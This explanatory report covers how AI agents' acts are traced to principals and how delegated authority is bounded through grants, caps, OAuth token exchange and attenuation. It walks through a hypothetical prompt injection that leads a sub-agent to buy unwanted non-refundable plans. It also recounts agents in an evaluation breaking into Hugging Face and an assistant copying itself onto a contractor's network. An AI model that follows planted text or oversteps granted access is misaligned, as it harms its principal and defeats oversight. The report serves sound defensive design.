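# Attribution and bounded authority when AI systems act on human instructions

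## What accountability needs when software acts for a person

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, with tools such as browsers, accounts and payment services. People already use agents to buy goods, book travel, write code and change business records. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal, the legal term for anyone who acts through someone else. Accountability means that a specific party must explain an act and bear its consequences. Agents make accountability harder to achieve because the software has no money of its own to pay with and no job to lose.

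Organisations have long managed imperfect human delegates, and much of what they learned also applies to AI agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, written for the Australian government, list narrow permissions for each role, a rule that nobody may both start and approve a consequential action, audit trails, and checks on suppliers. The threat of sanctions does not carry over, because a company can dismiss an employee or sue a contractor, but an agent may exist only for the length of one task. They therefore want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it. In practice, it is difficult to find that party and to know what it agreed to.

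### How an instruction turns into acts

Most software carries out the specific action its user chooses. A person who presses "place order" in a web shop has chosen the item, the price and the moment, so if the order is wrong, there is little doubt about whose order it was. An agent is given a goal and selects the steps itself.

Reid and colleagues describe the mechanism as a loop: plan how to make progress, act with the available tools, observe the outcome, repeat. A language model produces the plan as text. A program around the model, the harness, turns that text into an action such as a search or a payment, then feeds the result back to the model as new input. The harness can also pause the loop until a person approves the next step. ("Plan" is shorthand here. It means that the software produces outputs we would associate with planning if a person produced them, and it implies nothing about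 understanding or intent.)

In a hypothetical case, an office manager tells an agent to replace three laptops by Friday, buying from two approved suppliers and spending at most €4,500 in total and €1,500 per order. She doesn't say which laptops to buy or how to split the purchase between the suppliers. The agent finds and compares offers. At ordinary prices, three laptops would exceed the limit for a single order, so the agent prepares separate orders. If one supplier is out of stock, it tries the other. The manager chose none of these steps, and she used an agent so that she wouldn't have to.

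The agent may also hand part of the job to a sub-agent, another agent that works for it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task. If the manager's agent passes the ordering to a sub-agent, it also passes on some power to spend the office's money, and that power is now one step further from the person who gave the instruction.

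When Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026, they found mostly internal agents whose output a person could review or a program could check, and customer-facing agents under tight restrictions. Few organisations were deliberately connecting agents across business functions, though coding tools did launch worker agents for parts of a job. Purchasing is further along than this might suggest, and some agents already handle more than an order for three laptops. Agents from the company Pactum negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set parameters, with humans still acting for the suppliers.

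### The parties, and five words that people mix up

In the example, the office is the principal, and the manager speaks for it. The deployer is whoever puts the agent to use, which here is also the office. If the office had hired a purchasing firm to run the agent, the firm would be the deployer and the office would still be the principal. The provider builds or supplies the AI model or the agent, and the two can come from different companies. A tool operator runs a service through which the agent acts, such as the payment service. Third parties are anyone else the act affects, such as the laptop suppliers.

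The manager's instruction is also the start of a grant, which states what an agent may do for its principal and within what limits. The scope of a grant is the set of actions it allows, defined by type, object, amount, counterparty, time and purpose. Several other terms describe what can happen to an act under a grant, and people often confuse them.

| Term | What it settles | In the laptop purchase |
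|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Who or what is making a request | The supplier confirms that the request comes from the office's agent |
| Authorisation | What that agent may do | The payment service checks an order against the €1,500 cap |
| Attribution | Which agent did an act, and for which principal | An order leads back to an agent, and from the agent to the office |
| Accountability | Who must explain the act and bear its consequences | The office has to explain the purchase and live with it |
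| Liability | Who has a legal duty to compensate for harm or accept punishment | A court decides who pays if the purchase causes a loss |

An agent can prove its identity and still lack permission for what it is trying to do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, therefore argue that a service should be able to verify three things separately: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the agent has permission for the particular action. In their example of a holiday booking, the user could put a credit card number in the agent's instructions and ask it to respect a budget, but the budget would hold only if the model followed the instructions. Alternatively, a booking service could store the card and enforce a spending limit itself.

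Authorisation in turn has a technical sense and a legal one, and an action can be authorised in one sense but not the other. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu distinguish capability, what a system is able to do, from authority, the legitimate right to do it. Without a control that enforces this difference, software acts up to the limit of its capability. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) extend the point to systems whose controls work. Current protocols can establish that an agent exists and that it had technical permission, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether the person who granted the authority had it to grant. Blycha and colleagues call this the legal attribution gap. They also propose a registry to close it, which gives them some reason to see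 it as wide, but the core of their claim is hard to dispute, since a valid access token does not establish whether a particular manager may spend €4,500.

Reid and colleagues use "attribution" to mean assigning causal responsibility for an outcome. The table uses it in the narrower sense of knowing whose agent did what. The two senses are worth keeping separate because one can know exactly whose agent placed an order and have no idea why the order went wrong.

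### From the act to the agent, and from the agent to the principal

Attribution in the narrow sense requires two links, which *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) sets out separately. One ties an act to an agent, for instance through a digital signature that the agent attaches to each request. The other ties the agent to its principal, for instance through a register entry made when the agent was set up. Each link needs its own evidence, which a court or investigator then combines. If the supplier can link the order only to an agent, it can prove that a certain piece of software placed the order but cannot say for whom. A link from agent to principal, without the first link, tells the supplier that the office runs agents but does not show that one of them placed this order.

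Either link can fail while the other holds. Sub-agents, for example, can break the link from act to agent. In the identity system that He and colleagues describe, sub-agents can share their parent's signing key, so a signature identifies the cluster but not the member that acted. This may not matter for deciding who pays, since the cluster has one principal, but anyone trying to repair the faulty member can't tell from the signature which one it is.

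*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case set in 2030. A householder accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models, which consult an outside network-mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The investigators found the house easily, but nobody can establish which AI authorised the connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no one claims the agent named on the decision. Because several people and companies had software in the group, misidentifying the agent that acted can also mean attributing the action to the wrong person or company. Arbel and colleagues call the tie between an AI's action and a human principal "thin" identity, and compare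 it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers.

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and for a while the agents could not be linked to their principal. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and began to reconstruct what had happened, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in its own evaluation. The attack was attributed only when the companies connected their investigations. The attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene.

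The cause is that the evidence is split. The injured party sees the harmful acts, the source accounts and the network traffic. The model's provider sees the calls to its model and the customer account behind them, but not what the agent then did. Chocron and colleagues point out that human attackers leave victims in much the same position, and that ordinary investigation is good enough for single incidents, but they worry about the volume of incidents. They support this partly by analogy with software vulnerabilities. Reports to CVE, the public catalogue of these vulnerabilities, rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST, the US standards agency that adds detail to the entries, fell further behind while processing a record number. The analogy is suggestive, but a backlog of software flaws is quite different from a backlog of untraced agents.

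### Four ideas of accountability, and which of them helps the injured party

In current research and practice, He and colleagues find four views of what accountability consists of. The first is continuous observation of agents by operators or the public. The second is reputation, where agents have a lasting public identity and track record that others use to decide whether to deal with them. The third is prevention, where limits, isolated environments and permission checks block harmful acts beforehand. The fourth is attribution after the fact, which they define as a reliable path from an act to a definite legal principal, open only through due legal process. "Reliable" means that the path works when somebody lawfully invokes it, and "definite" means that it ends at a specific principal rather than a probable match.

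They argue by elimination that only attribution carries legal force for acts with legal consequences, such as fraud, injury, or breach of contract. Observing an anonymous agent, even in perfect detail, doesn't identify anyone to sue. A bad reputation warns future customers but doesn't compensate those already harmed. No preventive system catches everything, and people need a remedy for the harms it misses.

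He and colleagues argue this but do not test it against a body of cases. The weaker claim, that a legal remedy requires attribution, hardly needs testing, because a court cannot order an unknown person to pay. But they also class attribution as *sufficient* for a legal remedy, which seems wrong. An identified defendant may owe nothing. The injured party generally still has to show a legal ground for the claim and a loss that follows from the act, and the defendant has to be able to pay. Arbel and colleagues are more careful. They say that the law may or may not end up holding a human liable, and that where it should, identifying that human is the first step.

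The four ideas are also harder to separate than the elimination suggests. In the system that He and colleagues describe, linking an act to an agent depends on records that services keep of each agent's calls. Keeping those records is a kind of watching, even if they hold no names. Whether an act was a breach often depends on limits set in advance. Some redress doesn't need attribution at all, as when a shop takes back a faulty laptop without asking whose software ordered it.

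The most damaging objection, raised by He and colleagues themselves, is that a definite principal need not be the responsible one. Somebody can pay or coerce a real person to register agents, or steal that person's identity, and a later trace will then work as designed but identify that person instead of the culprit. In the researchers' system, a person passes the identity check once and can then link any number of agents, so one recruit can register many. They write that every real-name registration scheme has produced a market in verified accounts, and they assume theirs will too. Attribution therefore works best for principals with no reason to hide, such as an office buying laptops, and worst against deliberate fraudsters, whom victims most want to reach.

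Their design also puts victims at a disadvantage, because they cannot look up the principal and have to persuade the authorities to start a trace. For a loss of a few hundred euros, that may be no remedy at all. The paper deserves credit for stating both weaknesses plainly, since its authors helped to build and run the system and the first author has a commercial stake in it.

Arbel and colleagues argue that tracing acts to humans will not be enough, however well it works. Agents that run for long periods make many decisions that no human reviews, so in their view the law will also have to penalise and reward the agents themselves. Reid and colleagues, however, hold that an AI cannot be sanctioned. The disagreement depends on whether losing resources would change what an agent does, which it could do only if the agent had lasting goals and something to lose. Some agents may fit that description,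 but one created just to buy three laptops does not, so accountability for such errands has to rest on the link to a human principal.

### Three laptops for €4,470

The office's purchase goes wrong in a way that none of the four ideas covers well. The manager's agent passes the ordering to a sub-agent, which reads material containing a planted instruction to add a service plan to every machine. This is a prompt injection, meaning text that makes an agent follow someone other than its principal. Each laptop costs €1,200 and each plan costs a non-refundable €290. The sub-agent places three orders of €1,490 each, for a total of €4,470.

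The agents kept every limit the manager set. The office gets three laptops from approved suppliers by Friday, with each order €10 under its cap and the total €30 under the overall limit. But the laptops alone would have cost €3,600, so the office has spent €870 on plans that nobody there wanted. The manager's caps left some room for prices to vary, and the planted text led the agents to use that room to buy the plans.

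No one disputes that the orders came from the office's agent through the office's account, but this attribution doesn't settle whether the office should have to pay for the plans. The orders also pass preventive checks on supplier, date and amount. Bucci and Lu warn that a system can stay within a poorly defined scope and still produce a bad outcome, and that a chain of components can produce an outcome none of them was designed to produce, even if each stays within its authority. A human assistant sent to buy laptops would probably have asked before committing €870 to something else, but software, as Bucci and Lu describe it, acts as far as its rules permit. Tomašev and colleagues add that small mismatches of intent can spread as a chain of delegation gets longer, when each agent passes on whatever doesn't violate a hard rule. They also want stricter controls on irreversible acts, and buying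 a non-refundable plan is one.

Did an instruction to replace laptops cover service plans, and how could the manager have written it so that software could tell? How much spending power did the sub-agent need, and how much did it receive? Could the payment service have refused an order that was within every numerical limit, or should the word "non-refundable" have sent the decision back to a person? The supplier might reasonably ask whose agent it was dealing with and what that agent was allowed to buy.

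Other questions arise after the orders are placed. Do the records connect the plans to the planted text, or do they show only three valid orders? Can an investigator trace the orders to their source without a central file on what everyone's agents do? If whoever planted the text, the provider whose model followed it and the manager who set loose caps all contributed, how much of the outcome is each responsible for? Must the office honour the contracts for the plans, and who bears the €870 loss?

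## Turning an instruction into a bounded grant of authority

The office manager's limits let the service plans through because none of them concerned what else an order could contain. Software can refuse such an order only if somebody has written the grant as a rule it can check, and writing that rule means settling several points that the manager left open. One version looks like this:

```
principal: the office
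agent: purchasing-agent
action: place_order
object: laptop
max_quantity_total: 3
other_items: none
suppliers: [Supplier A, Supplier B]
max_per_order_eur: 1500
max_total_eur: 4500
amounts_include: [tax, delivery]
expires: Wednesday 17:00
non_refundable: ask the manager
purpose: replace laptops 017, 018 and 022
further_delegation: one level, same limits or narrower
anything_else: refuse
```

The manager specified the laptops, the suppliers, the amounts and the purpose. The other lines fill gaps that a human assistant would have filled with common sense. For example, she needs the laptops by Friday, so the authority to order them has to end earlier. It is also unclear whether she meant the €1,500 to include tax.

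The line "other_items: none" would have stopped the service plans, provided whoever checks the order can see the individual items. A payment service that receives only a total of €1,490 can't apply that line. The last line blocks anything the rule doesn't mention. South and colleagues describe a milder default, in which a person decides on anything the policy neither approves nor forbids.

### What each limit stops, and what gets past it

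| Limit | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The agent changes the office's bank details | Bad orders, since the agent may place orders |
| Object | An order for a television | A service plan that the supplier sells as part of the laptop |
| Counterparty | An order from an unknown web shop | Bad terms at an approved supplier |
| Amount per order | One laptop for €4,000 | Many orders just under the cap |
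| Total amount | Small orders that add up to a large sum | Waste below the total |
| Time | Orders after the job is over | Anything the agent does quickly |
| Purpose | A laptop for somebody's home | Misuse that looks the same as proper use |
| Further delegation | A long chain of unknown sub-agents | Mistakes by a permitted sub-agent |

Limiting which resources an agent can use is usually easier than limiting which actions it can take. Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that agents can trigger so many different actions that nobody could list all the permitted ones, whereas an organisation already has rules about who may use which resources. The office has one payment account and two approved suppliers, but no one could write down everything an agent with a browser might do. A resource limit also rules out many actions indirectly, because an agent without access to the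 payroll system can't change a salary. But access to a resource can allow more than the task requires. An agent that can place orders through the supplier account can also cancel them or change the delivery address. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want permissions to specify the operations allowed on each resource, such as reading certain rows of a database without changing them.

To apply the per-order cap, a program only has to compare the order's price with the cap. To apply the total cap, it needs a running record of every order, including those whose outcome is unclear. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a purchase request that times out. The purchase may have gone through anyway, so a second attempt could buy a second item. The record is worth keeping because an agent can get around a per-order cap by splitting a purchase, as the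 manager's agent did for a good reason.

### Why purpose is the hardest limit to express

A program can check most of the limits against the order or a record of earlier orders, but it can't check the purpose of the order this way. An order for a €1,200 laptop from Supplier A looks the same whether the machine will replace laptop 017 or go to the manager's nephew.

In *SkillScope*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty in agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code. The same action by the same skill can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. *SkillScope* counts an action as excessive if it falls outside the authority the user's request conveys, or if the task does not need it.

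The permissions a task needs depend on how the agent does it. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways to prepare a report from approved records. One plan processes the records on the office's own machines. The other retrieves a broader dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every one of its permissions, even though the first produces an equally good report and discloses less. They conclude that an agent should compare plans before anyone decides which permissions it needs. If A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires and G is the set available under the grant, the agent should look for an adequate plan with A(π) ⊆ G, meaning that the grant already includes every permission the plan requires. It should ask for more only if it finds no such plan.

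A grant's purpose can also lapse without any visible change to the grant. Bucci points out in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* that credentials encode what a delegate may do, but not why, or whether the reason still holds. If a technician repairs the old laptops on Tuesday, the purpose is gone, but every number in the grant stays the same.

In practice, people replace the purpose with conditions that software can check. With the asset numbers in the rule above, a program could refuse a second replacement for laptop 017, but it couldn't detect someone taking a new laptop home. People could use a language model to assess the purpose from context, but planted text can mislead that model too.

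### Full, scoped, conditional and group grants

Ibrahim and Li distinguish six types of delegation. Under a full grant, the agent may do anything its principal may do, which amounts to impersonation. If the manager gave the agent her login, it could approve invoices and read personnel files as well as buy laptops. A scoped grant covers only some of the principal's actions or resources. A conditional grant holds only in certain circumstances, such as while the agent runs inside the company network. A time-limited grant is a special case of a conditional grant. A group grant takes effect only when several people agree, such as two managers out of three. A depth-bounded grant limits how many times agents may pass the authority on, and a limit of zero means they may not pass it on at all.

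These types can be combined. The laptop rule is scoped, time-limited and depth-bounded, and the office could add a group grant for purchases above €4,500.

Ibrahim and Li represent users, agents and resources as points in a graph, with permissions as the links between them. An agent gets access to a resource only when a user with access to it has delegated authority to the agent, the delegation covers that resource, and the agent is working in a context that allows access. In their example, Bob may view an engineering folder and lets an agent act for him for one hour. The agent can view the folder while it has an active session in the engineering area. When the hour ends or the session leaves that area, the agent loses access without anyone editing the folder's own permissions. The basic model has no general way to count approvals, so a separate trusted check has to confirm a group's approvals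 before its grant enters the graph.

### How wide a grant should be

Two of the task characteristics that Tomašev and colleagues list are especially useful for deciding how much freedom an agent should get within these forms: whether someone can undo the result, and how easily someone can check it. Comparing laptop prices is safe on both counts, so the agent can have wide access to product pages. A refundable order should have a cap, but the office can check it against the invoice and send the laptop back. Checking a non-refundable service plan after buying it would only reveal the loss, so the grant should leave that decision to a person.

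Checking matters even when a mistake is reversible, since the office can't return a bad laptop if it hasn't noticed that the laptop is bad. Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", which means delegating a task only if someone can verify its outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator splits the task into smaller parts. "Buy good laptops" would fail this test, but "buy laptops with at least 16 GB of memory and a two-year guarantee" would pass because a program can compare both figures with the product description.

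The same reasoning applies to how long a permission lasts. Tomašev and colleagues accept standing permissions for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, they want permissions that last only for the immediate task, with human approval where appropriate. Agents with a poor reputation would also face caps on the value of each transaction. They concede that for short, low-stakes tasks, the overhead of negotiation and checking can exceed the value of the task.

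Their proposal leaves a practical problem because reversibility often depends on contract terms and timing as well as the type of action. An order that the office can return for 14 days becomes irreversible on day 15. A rule about refunds works only if the supplier provides its terms in a form software can read.

Yan (2026) writes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that most existing systems define permissions through technical units such as tools and their inputs. Yan instead asked participants to set one standing rule for each category of consequence before a simulated day with an agent. A manager can probably decide about "purchases we can't get refunded" more easily than about the inputs of an ordering tool.

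### From ordinary language to a rule that a person can review

Few managers would write the laptop rule by hand. They could leave the limits in ordinary language and rely on the model to follow them, but South and colleagues consider this too unreliable, because a phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. Formal permission languages, such as the XML-based standard XACML, are precise. However, their rules get long, need updating for each system, and describe open-ended tasks badly. South and colleagues propose to combine the two approaches in three steps:

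1. The user writes the limits in ordinary language. In their example, the agent may read and write the directories about "projectAlpha" but may not open the financial folders.
2. A language model translates this into a formal policy. It lists the projectAlpha resources and explicitly denies access to a folder called "financials2023".
3. The user reviews the policy, corrects it if necessary, and finalises it.

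From then on, conventional software applies the policy. Planted text may still mislead the agent, but the agent can't open the financial folder. In the laptop case, the manager would type her sentence and see a draft like the rule above. Perhaps most usefully, she would notice that it contains a decision about refunds that she hadn't thought about.

South and colleagues also describe how the method can fail. The user may overlook a subtle translation error, especially as policies get longer. Planted text could reach the translating model and make it write a wider policy than the user intended. Policies also go out of date. If a "financials2024" folder is later added to a projectAlpha directory, a rule that blocks only the 2023 folder may let the agent into the new one.

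The human review is a weak safeguard if people skim. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully. That figure is self-reported, and an office manager reviewing a page of formal policy might read less carefully.

South and colleagues left testing the translation step to future work. Later results suggest that models write syntactically valid rules far more reliably than correct ones. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) examined rules that a model wrote directly in Rego, a policy language. Ownership conditions were missing from 60% of the policies that needed them, and status conditions from 44%. Without an ownership condition, a rule meant to let staff edit their own orders would let them edit everyone's. In a similar error, a permission for "the assigned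 nurse" became a permission for every nurse. Models also often left out the active rule that a prohibition needs, producing policies that passed the syntax checks but blocked nothing. The percentages describe the baseline that the paper sets out to improve on, so they show how models perform without safeguards rather than the best they can do.

Automatic repair fixes the formal errors. In *Reparo* (2026), models wrote policies from the contents of software repositories, then corrected them using a validator's error messages. After repair, 99–100% of the policies were valid. For one policy system, OpenFGA, the number of valid policies rose from 73 of 75 to all 75. But valid only means that the validator accepts the policy, and it could accept one that lets every nurse in. *Reparo* therefore measures separately how often the policies make the intended decisions. *Autoformalization of Agent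 Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) makes a similar distinction while the policy is being written. One check looks for syntax errors and contradictions, another compares the policy with the spirit of the original instructions, and the model revises its draft in response.

To measure whether a policy matches an intention, researchers need to know the correct policy, which existing collections of requirements didn't include. *AutoCedar* (2026) builds its 200 reference cases from exact specifications. A conventional program compiles each specification into a correct policy, and a language model then rewrites the specification as an ordinary organisational requirement. This is a neat solution, but requirements derived from exact specifications are probably clearer than what a busy manager types.

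### Do models choose the narrowest permission that will do?

The principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, holds that a program should have only the privileges its job requires. Companies usually assign permissions by role instead, because nobody could reconfigure an employee's access for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that per-task permissions are practical for agents, because their tasks arrive as text and software can work out a permission set for each one. Withholding all other credentials prevents an agent from misusing them, however capable it is.

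Even with a well-chosen set, an agent may have several permitted ways to do the job, some more powerful than others. The ToolPrivBench benchmark tests which one it chooses. Each scenario offers ordinary tools and three higher-privilege tools, any one of which is enough for the task. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, so the agent can try again or turn to a more powerful tool.

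*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) ran all 544 scenarios under five conditions. In some conditions, each tool's description ended with a label giving its privilege class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. The labels worked better when combined with an explicit instruction to use the least privilege. They are easy to add, and the laptop agent's ordering tools could have similar ones. However, the labels are only advice, and a model can ignore them, particularly after a failed call.

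Training can also help. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small 4-billion-parameter model to avoid using more authority than a task needs. They defined in advance how much authority was sufficient for each task and measured the excess. In a 400-task study, events with excess authority fell by 6.99 percentage points, and the model kept its earlier capabilities. Tu and Tu present this as an extra layer that does not replace permission checks, and the size of the improvement supports that modest conclusion. The method also needs someone to define sufficient authority for the training tasks, which is hard to do for an open-ended errand.

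Common security tests can miss the problem. They measure how often an attack succeeds and how often the agent completes its task. *Ajar* (2026) points out that both figures depend on the model as well as the defence around it. If the model ignores planted text, the attack fails even when the defence would have allowed the harmful action. *Ajar* instead tests which unnecessary actions a defence would allow. By this measure, the manager's original limits were too loose, and they would have been just as loose if the sub-agent had ignored the planted text and bought only laptops.

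### Grants that are too broad, last too long or combine badly

Granting software broader permissions than it needs is an old problem. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined serverless applications, which are programs that run on a cloud company's machines when needed. It found that 184 of them (23.3%) had at least one wildcard permission, which covers a whole range of operations. Only 52 (6.6%) followed the recommended practice of setting permissions for each function separately.

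General-purpose agents add to the problem because their tasks vary so much that a permission set covering all of them will often exceed what any one task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) discusses an attack that a read-only credential for one code repository would have prevented. But the user's next task, fixing a failing build, needs permission to write code, and the one after that may need another repository. It is tempting to widen the credential once and leave it that way.

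That produces a standing grant, one without a defined end. Standing grants accumulate and remain in force after the reasons for them are gone. Bucci's test is whether a grant is still justified, and an expiry date only limits how long an unjustified grant can do damage. If the agent has ordered all three laptops by Monday, its power to order should end then, even though the rule runs until Wednesday. The three-laptop limit ends that power automatically, which is a good reason to set a quantity as well as a date.

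Separate grants can also combine to allow something nobody intended. If one grant lets the agent add stationery shops to the list of approved suppliers, and another lets it buy laptops from anyone on that list, the agent can buy laptops from a shop that nobody has vetted for expensive equipment. Each grant looks reasonable alone, so a reviewer has to consider them together, and Bucci finds that the layer that would do this is missing. The permissions may also be spread across several agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations across an organisation at the design stage.

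### How much an agent can spend before someone stops it

Suppose the laptop agent malfunctions and places a €1,500 order every two minutes, and the office needs 30 minutes to notice and revoke the grant. If the only spending limit is €1,500 per order, the agent can place 15 orders, for a total of €22,500. Every order respects the limit. With a total cap of €4,500, the agent has to stop after three orders, six minutes in. In general:

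exposure = the smaller of (total cap) and (cap per order × number of orders before revocation)

Faster revocation is a poor substitute for the total cap. If the office cut its response time to 15 minutes, the agent could still place seven orders and spend €10,500. To match the cap, the office would have to revoke the grant before the fourth order, in under eight minutes, and few offices watch their purchasing that closely.

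The cap works only if all the agents spending under it share one count. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that uses two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Both keep to their limits, but together they buy two items. If the laptop agent gave each of two sub-agents its own €4,500 limit, the possible spending would double to €9,000. Zhou and Zhang propose reserving part of the shared limit before each purchase, with the check and the reservation done in a single step so that two agents can't both claim the last item. After a timeout, the system should keep the reservation until the supplier confirms what happened. This can delay useful work, but releasing the money too early could let an agent buy an extra laptop.

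Revocation may also take effect some time after the manager clicks "revoke". An order can go out while the revocation is still on its way, and Bucci regards this race as unavoidable. The 30 minutes must therefore include the time until the suppliers and the payment service stop accepting the agent's orders. As Zhou and Zhang note, revoking the agent's credential does not cancel a request it has already submitted, so the office would still have to cancel or return those orders one by one. The calculation also leaves out some losses. If the agent has sent a supplier the office's staff list, a spending cap doesn't limit the harm and revocation can't undo the disclosure.

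## Passing authority down a chain of agents

The laptop rule allows one further level of delegation, so the purchasing agent may bring in a sub-agent to place the orders. The easiest way to get the supplier and the payment service to accept the sub-agent's requests is to give it the manager's password. Attribution then fails at the first step, because the supplier's log would show the manager's account for every order, whether she, the purchasing agent or the sub-agent placed it. If she denied ordering the service plans, nobody could check her denial against the log. She also couldn't cut off only the sub-agent, because changing the password would lock out every agent that used the old one.

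*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, A receives B's rights and a service cannot distinguish A from B. Under delegation, A keeps its own identity and the service can identify it as acting for B. Even impersonation can be limited in scope and time, whereas a shared password usually has no such limits.

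### Access tokens instead of passwords

OAuth is a widely used framework that lets software act for a user without knowing the user's password. The manager logs in to an authorization server that the payment service trusts, where she approves the permissions the agent has requested. The server then issues an access token, a string of characters that the agent attaches to each request. The token typically has an expiry time, an audience (the service that should accept it) and a scope, which in OAuth is a list of permission names such as `place_order`. If the token leaks, the thief gets only those permissions, and the manager doesn't need to change her password.

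Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. If the purchasing agent hands its bearer token to the sub-agent, the password problem returns on a smaller scale. The payment service receives a valid token and cannot detect that a different agent is using it.

Scopes are also less precise than the laptop rule. When an agent requests several permissions at several services in one token, Jones and colleagues treat this as a request for every permission at every service. A token for `read_prices` and `place_order` at Suppliers A and B therefore lets the agent order from B, even if the manager wanted B only for price comparisons. To avoid this, the agent would need a separate token for each supplier.

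### Token exchange and the nested "act" claim

Token exchange lets the sub-agent get a token of its own. In the laptop purchase it would work like this:

1. The sub-agent sends the authorization server the purchasing agent's token. This is the subject token, and it identifies the party whose authority is in use, here the office.
2. It adds an actor token, which identifies the sub-agent itself, and specifies the payment service as the target.
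3. The server validates both tokens, applies its own policy and issues a new token for that service.
4. The sub-agent presents the new token with its order.

The server can issue a token that identifies both the office and the sub-agent only if it receives an actor token, which is optional. Otherwise, it can issue only an impersonation token, which identifies just the office. A subject token can also contain a `may_act` entry, which specifies in advance who may become the actor.

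The contents of the new token might look like this, with some technical fields left out:

```
{
  "sub": "office",
  "aud": "https://payments.example",
  "scope": "place_order",
  "act": {
    "sub": "ordering-sub-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "purchasing-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

Each entry of this kind is called a claim. The top-level `sub` identifies the subject, the outer `act` identifies the agent now making the request, and each `act` nested inside it identifies an earlier agent. A reader can follow the chain from the sub-agent back through the purchasing agent to the office.

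However, the standard requires the payment service to base its access decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed for information only. If the office had stopped trusting the purchasing agent, the service would not be allowed to refuse the order because that agent appeared one level down in the chain. The rule keeps access decisions simple. It is also cautious in one respect, since the service relies entirely on the authorization server to identify the earlier agents. But it means that recording earlier actors in the standard way has no effect on what the chain is allowed to do.

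The nested claim also omits the limits that applied at each step. A later investigator would learn that the purchasing agent came before the sub-agent, but not whether the purchasing agent had passed on a cap of €1,250 or €1,500.

Revoking the purchasing agent's token also does not necessarily invalidate the sub-agent's, because Jones and colleagues treat an exchange as a single event that does not tie the new token closely to the old one. Short token lifetimes limit the damage. The standard's examples include tokens that last one minute and one hour. The malfunctioning agent that orders every two minutes with no total cap would place one order with the first and 30 with the second.

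### Attenuation as a subset relation

Attenuation is the rule that authority may become narrower as it passes down a chain, but never wider. If G₀ is the set of actions that the manager's grant allows, and G₁ to Gₙ are the sets that each agent passes to the next, the rule is:

G₀ ⊇ G₁ ⊇ G₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Gₙ

Suppose G₀ allows laptop orders of up to €1,500 from Supplier A or B until Wednesday at 17:00. The purchasing agent may pass on authority for orders of up to €1,250 from Supplier A until Tuesday, because G₀ already allows all of those orders. It may not remove the supplier restriction, even if it lowers the cap to €1,000, because the new grant would then allow orders from Supplier C, which G₀ does not.

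Token exchange allows attenuation without requiring it. The server may issue a narrower token, and the standard leaves that to local policy.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) trace authority from a human through the deploying organisation, a main agent and its sub-agents to the tool that carries out the action. In a well-formed system, authority narrows along the way. They add that real delegation can branch and merge, which causes problems that the subset rule (each agent's authority must be a subset of its delegator's) does not catch. Sub-agents on separate branches can each keep to a limit and together exceed it. When branches merge, one agent may hold authority from two principals. A purchasing agent that works for two offices could use only genuine permissions and still buy the first office's laptops through the second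 office's account. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses authority that the requester lacks.

### The 2026 drafts

Several engineers have proposed OAuth extensions that would make the chain more informative or harder to falsify. They published these proposals as Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardises OAuth. Drafts are not standards, and they lapse after six months unless their authors renew them. In *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, Thilina and Dissanayaka (2025) proposed that the user's consent screen should identify the specific agent requesting access. They last revised the draft in August 2025, and the IETF now lists it as expired.

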